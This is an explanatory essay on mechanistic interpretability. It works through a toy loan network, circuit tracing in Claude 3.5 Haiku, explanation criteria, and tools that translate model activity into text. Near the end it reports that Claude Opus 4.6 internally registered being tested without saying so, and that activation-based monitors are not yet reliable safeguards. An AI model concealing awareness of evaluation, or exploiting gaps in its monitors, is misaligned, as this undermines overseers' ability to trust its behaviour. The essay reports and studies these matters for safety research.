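Sharkey and colleagues divide the work into three steps: splitting the network into parts, describing what each part does, and checking whether the descriptions are right. The lender's two-unit network is small enough to show how this works. Unit A outputs 1 if the applicant has been in the job for two years or more, and 0 otherwise. Unit B outputs income − 2 × debt + 20 × A − 40, and the network approves the application if the result is zero or more.

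An analyst who has the network but not this description might run a few hundred applications and notice that A is usually 1 for people who own their homes. As with the lender's verdicts, this is only because owners have usually been in their jobs longer. To find out what A responds to, the analyst has to change an applicant's details and see whether A changes. Raising the applicant's time in the job from one year to two switches A from 0 to 1, while changing income or debt has no effect on A.

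The analyst also needs to know whether the rest of the network uses A. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, following the philosopher Jacqueline Harding, set three conditions for saying that some internal activity represents a property:

- *Information.* The activity correlates with the property. The analyst can tell from A whether someone has two years in their job.
- *Use.* The network performs its task worse without that information. If the analyst fixes A at 0, Ben's result drops from 1 to 45 − 24 − 40 = −19, and the network wrongly refuses him.
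- *Misrepresentation.* Someone can make the network get the property wrong. If the analyst copies the value of A from Ben's application into Ana's, her result becomes 50 − 24 + 20 − 40 = 6, and the network approves her as though she had been in her job for two years.

The parts are much harder to find in large networks because single units often seem to respond to several unrelated things. One common remedy is to train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the first network's activity as a combination of a few features from a very long list. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that this method relies on a theory that only a few features are active at a time and that their effects add up.

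### How a language model gets from Dallas to Austin

In 2025 Jack Lindsey, Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a set of case studies of Claude 3.5 Haiku. In one, they asked the model to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it correctly answered "Austin". The model would give the same answer whether it first worked out that Dallas is in Texas or simply used a stored link between Dallas and Austin.

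The researchers built a replacement for parts of the model from features that people could interpret more easily, then traced how strongly each feature affected others on this sentence. They found that features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for naming a capital to produce "Austin". A weaker route led directly from Dallas to Austin, so the model used both methods at once.

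The researchers tested this account by intervening on the original model. When they replaced the Texas features with California features taken from a sentence about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence for the two-step route. If the model had only a stored link from Dallas to Austin, this replacement should not have produced California's capital.

The account still leaves a lot out. The features don't reproduce all of the model's activity, so the researchers' diagrams include the remainder as unexplained error. Their method also takes as given which earlier words the model's attention draws information from at each point, and doesn't explain why it draws on those words. They reported that the diagrams gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successful studies captured only a small part of the model's mechanisms.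 They chose the prompts, so the figure doesn't measure how much of the model's overall behaviour they can explain, and "satisfying" is their own judgement. The interventions are better evidence than that judgement, since people often feel they understand mechanisms that they don't.

### Predicting a network and describing its steps

Sharkey and colleagues see the purpose of studying a network's mechanisms as reaching concrete scientific and engineering goals. In their view, people understand a mechanism to the extent that their account of it lets them predict the network's behaviour or achieve other practical aims, such as controlling the network. This is close to the view that understanding is an ability.

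Ayonrinde and Jaburi instead start from what an explanation describes. They count an explanation as valid mechanistic interpretability only if it meets four conditions.

| Condition | What it requires | A claim about the lender that fails it |
|---|---|---|
| Model-level | It concerns the network, not the larger system around it. | "Staff recheck every refusal, so few are mistakes." |
| Ontic | It refers to things that really exist in the network. | "It works like a cautious bank manager." |
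| Causal-mechanistic | It follows the steps from input to output without gaps. | "Home owners get more loans." |
| Falsifiable | It makes predictions that could turn out wrong. | "It gives every fact the weight it deserves." |

They also distinguish behavioural from explanatory faithfulness. An account is *behaviourally* faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network, and *explanatorily* faithful if its intermediate steps match the network's activity layer by layer.

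The lender's printed rule has the first kind but not the second. Under the rule, the lender compares an applicant's score with one of two bars, 20 or 40. The network instead adds 20 points to the score of anyone with two years in their job, then compares every score with 40. The two procedures give the same verdict on every possible applicant, so nobody could tell them apart by testing applications.

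The difference matters as soon as someone edits the network. Suppose the lender wants to be more generous to people who are new to their jobs, and a programmer who has read only the printed rule changes the 40 to 35. The bar for new employees falls to 35, as intended, but the bar for everyone else also falls, from 20 to 15, because the same number applies to both groups. The programmer's account of the network had predicted every verdict correctly before this edit.

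The two standards differ when the only goal is to predict verdicts, and differ less as people add goals that involve changing the network. This is a reason to prefer the definition by Sharkey and colleagues, which can be as demanding as the task requires. Someone who plans to repair a model therefore needs more than a record of good predictions.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge a drawback of requiring explanations to be model-level. People mostly deal with systems, in which a model may use tools, search for information or work with other models. If the lender's software looks up each applicant's debts and sometimes finds the wrong person, a perfect account of the network won't explain the resulting refusals.

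### Why shorter accounts can be better

A complete printout of a network's weights and calculations can meet all four conditions, although nobody can follow it. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) therefore proposes a list of "explanatory virtues" for comparing valid explanations, and treats these virtues as signs that an explanation is true. It gives the most weight to simplicity, success on data that the explanation wasn't built to fit, and being hard to vary, which means that nobody can improve the explanation by tinkering with it.

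They connect simplicity with compression. A list of the verdicts on the lender's 830,000 or so possible applications takes about 830,000 bits, one for each. The printed rule takes roughly 100 characters, or 800 bits at eight bits per character, and anyone who can subtract can recover the whole list from it. The rule is short because the verdicts follow a pattern, and a reader can learn the pattern from the rule. Compression alone isn't enough, because a zip file of the verdicts would also be much shorter than the list, but nobody would learn anything from reading it.

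There are several ways to measure simplicity, and they can disagree. One can count the things an explanation mentions, the length of its text, or the length of the shortest computer program that would generate it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi then define an explanation E as hard to vary if no small edit increases

log(accuracy of E) − complexity of E

Accuracy here is the probability that E assigns to the observed data. With base-2 logarithms, both terms are in bits, so an extra clause is worth including only if it reduces the error by more bits than it takes to write.

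Oddly, this means that which rule scores better can depend on the number of records. The rule "approve at 20" leaves out job length and is right about 90% of applicants. If it is treated as 90% reliable, encoding its errors takes about 0.47 bits per applicant. Adding "or 40 for under two years in the job" removes the errors and takes 36 characters, or 288 bits. With the records of 1,000 applicants, the clause saves about 469 bits, well over the 288 it adds. With 500 records, it saves only about 235, so the shorter rule scores better even though it is wrong about Ana.

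Simplicity is therefore a good guide to the truth only when there is enough evidence to outweigh it. Researchers who have the network can generate more evidence by running it. But the formula gives little reason to mention anything rare, and some of a network's most important faults may be rare.

A method called compact proofs combines accuracy and simplicity more strictly. Researchers turn an account of a network into a mathematical proof that the network achieves at least a certain level of performance. The crudest proof consists of running the network on every input, which requires no understanding. A good account makes a shorter proof possible. For example, one could prove that the lender's network approves everybody with two years in their job and a score of at least 20 by trying hundreds of thousands of applications. A shorter proof notes that A is 1 for all of these applicants, so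 B equals the score minus 20 and can't be negative. According to Ayonrinde and Jaburi, Jason Gross and colleagues showed in 2024 that accounts more faithful to a network's mechanisms led to shorter proofs and stronger guarantees. Nobody yet knows how to get useful guarantees for much larger models with this method.

Most other methods do badly on unification, the virtue of explaining many things with the same few ideas. Researchers tend to study one circuit at a time and have few general laws about which circuits a network will contain. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare listing a model's features to naming every beetle in a forest without learning how beetles evolved.

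### Several accounts of the same network

Two teams, one led by Bilal Chughtai and the other by Dashiell Stander, studied small networks that had learned to combine mathematical operations, such as two successive rearrangements of five objects. Each team found what looked like a valid mechanism, but the two mechanisms were inconsistent, so at least one account had to be wrong or incomplete.

In 2024, Wilson Wu and colleagues used compact proofs to re-examine these networks. They couldn't derive any useful guarantee of accuracy from the earlier accounts alone. With their own more complete account, they could guarantee an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the networks they had trained on rearrangements of five objects, in about a third of the time it would take to check every input. In this case, a stricter test helped to settle a disagreement that the usual tests had left open. But they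 could give no such guarantee for the other 55% of the networks, even though the networks were tiny and the task was fully known.

The problem may be more general. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Maxime Méloux and colleagues trained very small networks on simple logical functions and systematically searched for explanations of how the networks worked. They found many different circuits that reproduced a network's behaviour, and several ways of interpreting a single circuit, all of which passed standard tests. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if enough data would leave only one possible value. If explanations of networks aren't identifiable, finding one that passes the tests doesn't show that it is the right one.

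In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) also warn that apparent findings can arise by chance. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis appeared to find brain activity that tracked the people's emotions, because it didn't correct for the many comparisons it made. Researchers have since used feature attribution, sparse autoencoders and even methods that intervene on the network to produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing.

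Suppose someone checks 10,000 units of an untrained network for a correlation with job length, and accepts any result that chance would produce one time in 20. About 500 units will pass by chance. Méloux and colleagues recommend treating an explanation as a statistical estimate, with a stated uncertainty, and testing it against specific alternatives. A natural first check would be to run the same method on an untrained network. If it finds equally convincing features there, the features it finds in the trained network are not evidence of what that network has learned.

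#### Whether there is one right way to divide a network

Some disagreements between accounts may not need settling. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, question the assumption that a network has one true set of parts. Biologists study organs, cells and molecules without asking which is the real mechanism. When researchers use sparse autoencoders to find more features in a network, one feature often splits into several finer ones, and many regard this as a sign that they haven't yet found the true features. Williams and colleagues suggest that the right level of detail may depend on whether someone wants to control a model's outputs, understand how it generalises or detect deception.

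The lender's network could have had one unit for people with two to five years in their job and another for people with more than five, each adding 20 points. It would be correct to say that the network adds 20 points for two years or more in a job, and also correct to describe the two units separately. Ana needs only the simpler description, but a programmer who wanted to give long-serving employees a larger bonus would need to know about both units.

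This defence works for accounts that differ in detail, but not for accounts that contradict each other about the same steps, as those of Chughtai's and Stander's teams did. The claims that the lender's network has one bar and that it has two can't both be true of what happens inside it, even though each may be useful to somebody.

A more optimistic view is that networks already come in understandable parts. Cammarata defends this view in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire. The best-known evidence against it was a neuron in an image model that responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. Many researchers concluded that networks pack unrelated things together when they run out of neurons. Cammarata argues that they misread this evidence, which came largely from the design of an early image model, and that most neurons that seem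 to detect unrelated things began by detecting one thing and expanded from there. For example, a neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activity) have one main job, about 7% have two related ones, and about 2–4% are not yet understood. Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis and notes that these percentages depend on what counts as one job. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, by its most generous measure.

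The figures describe individual neurons rather than the network's behaviour. Someone could know the main function of 97% of a network's neurons and still be unable to say why it gave a particular answer, much as someone could know what each employee of a bank does and not know why the bank refused a loan. A second post from Goodfire deals with performance more directly. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) summarises its finding that removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations in one kind of language model raised prediction error by only 2.9%. This suggests that the model's predictions depend mostly on a small share of its neuron activations. But an average over ordinary text can hide a large effect on unusual inputs, which are often the ones that worry people.

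### Translating internal activity into text

In 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described the goal of interpretability research as something like a highly accurate MRI scan that would fully reveal a model's inner workings, and he thought recent breakthroughs had put the field on the right track. Lindsey, writing for Anthropic's interpretability team in December 2026, reports that complete accounts of models' mechanisms have been hard to obtain. The team has turned towards nearer-term safety work, partly because newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people learn less from reading what the models write.

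Translating internal activity into text has worked better. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, although Lindsey's team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

One of these tools is the natural language autoencoder, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced. It consists of two language models, both of which begin as copies of the model that the researchers want to study:

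1. The first model receives a list of numbers, the studied model's activity at one point, and writes a description of it.
2. The second model receives only the description and tries to recover the numbers.
3. Training changes both models to make the recovered numbers closer to the originals.

If someone can rebuild the activity from a description, the description must contain a good deal of information about the activity. In the lender's network, someone could recover both A = 0 and B = −14 from "new to her job, with a score of 26", but not from "a risky applicant".

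Rebuilding the numbers doesn't guarantee that the description is true. The two models could in principle develop a private code in which "a risky applicant" always stood for −14, whether or not the applicant was risky. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that their training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being faithful or even readable. But they found that the descriptions became more informative during training, for instance about a user's occupation when the model could infer it from the conversation.

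The researchers also used the method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. Some descriptions indicated that the model had registered that it was probably being tested, even though its written answers didn't mention this. They checked such findings with other methods, including changing the prompts. In a separate test, AI agents had to work out what was wrong with a model that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave. Agents that could read the descriptions did better than those that couldn't.

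Another tool, the J-lens, reads out the concepts a model represents in its middle layers, based on how changes there would affect what comes later. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a version that more reliably identifies the intermediate results of a model's reasoning. For the sentence about Dallas, such a tool would ideally show "Texas".

These tools describe a model's activity at particular points, but not the mechanism that produces its output. If Ana learned that the lender's network had registered "new to her job", she would have a good idea what to ask about next. She still wouldn't know that it was worth 20 points, or that it made a difference in her case. To find that out, someone would have to change the activity and run the network again.

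### Who understands when nobody grasps the whole

AI systems now write many of the descriptions, and Cammarata wants agents to run the experiments too. The resulting account of an entire network could be accurate but much too long for anyone to read, in which case it is unclear who, if anyone, would understand the network.

Suppose one analyst knows only what unit A does and another knows only what unit B does. The first knows that one more year in Ana's job would change A to 1, and the second knows that changing A to 1 would add 20 points. Neither can tell Ana on their own that the extra year would get her the loan. If they talk, they can quickly work this out, and both will then understand something neither did before.

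If a network has millions of features, no conversation could bring them all together in one person's head. Philosophers who think that understanding means grasping how things are connected would have to say either that nobody understands such a network or that a group can grasp something its members don't. Those who think understanding is an ability can more easily say that the group understands the network, since the analysts and their tools may together be able to answer any what-if question. But a person who types a question into a tool and reads the answer has only looked it up, like Ana with the web page that returns verdicts.

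It seems best to say that people understand the parts of a network they can reason about for themselves. If a researcher reads that a model represents Texas as an intermediate step before answering "Austin", and predicts what will happen if someone replaces Texas with California, the researcher understands that step, whether a person or a machine wrote the description. For the rest of the network, the researcher relies on the tools used to analyze it. This is reasonable if people have tested those tools on models whose workings they already know.

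Ayonrinde and Jaburi worry about a future in which machines make discoveries that no human understands, and people live in a world built on that knowledge. They hope people can learn what the machines have learned. Some of a network's concepts will be unfamiliar to people at first but teachable. Others might be "alien", meaning that no explanation could convey them to people. The strong version of their conjecture is that people can understand everything important in such systems, given enough time and good tools, and the weak version is that they can understand most of it.

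### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a program from DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself and became much stronger than any human. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Lisa Schut and colleagues tested whether people could be taught some of its concepts. They looked for patterns in the network's internal activity that distinguished the lines of play AlphaZero preferred from worse ones. They kept only the patterns that another network could learn from examples and that fitted AlphaZero's games better than human games.

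The concepts had no names, so the researchers taught them through chess positions. Four leading grandmasters took part, in three stages:

1. They tried to find the best moves in a set of positions.
2. They saw the moves AlphaZero would have chosen in those positions.
3. They tried new positions that illustrated the same concepts.

All four players found AlphaZero's moves more often in the last stage than in the first. Any improvement is notable because they were among the strongest players in the world and had little left to learn from ordinary teaching.

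With only four people and a small set of positions, the study was too small to measure the size of the effect. It also had no comparison group who practised without seeing AlphaZero's moves, so some of the improvement could have come from practice or from getting used to the kind of position the researchers chose. The researchers had already discarded concepts that their student network couldn't learn, so the result shows that some of AlphaZero's unfamiliar concepts can probably be taught to people, but not how many are beyond human understanding.

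The test was a form of forward simulation, since the grandmasters scored by matching AlphaZero's choices in new positions. It measured whether they could use a concept, not whether they could state it. The grandmasters gained what Buschmeier and colleagues call enabledness. A grandmaster who finds the right move without being able to say what the position shares with the earlier ones may play better chess, but could explain the concept to a student only by showing the same examples.
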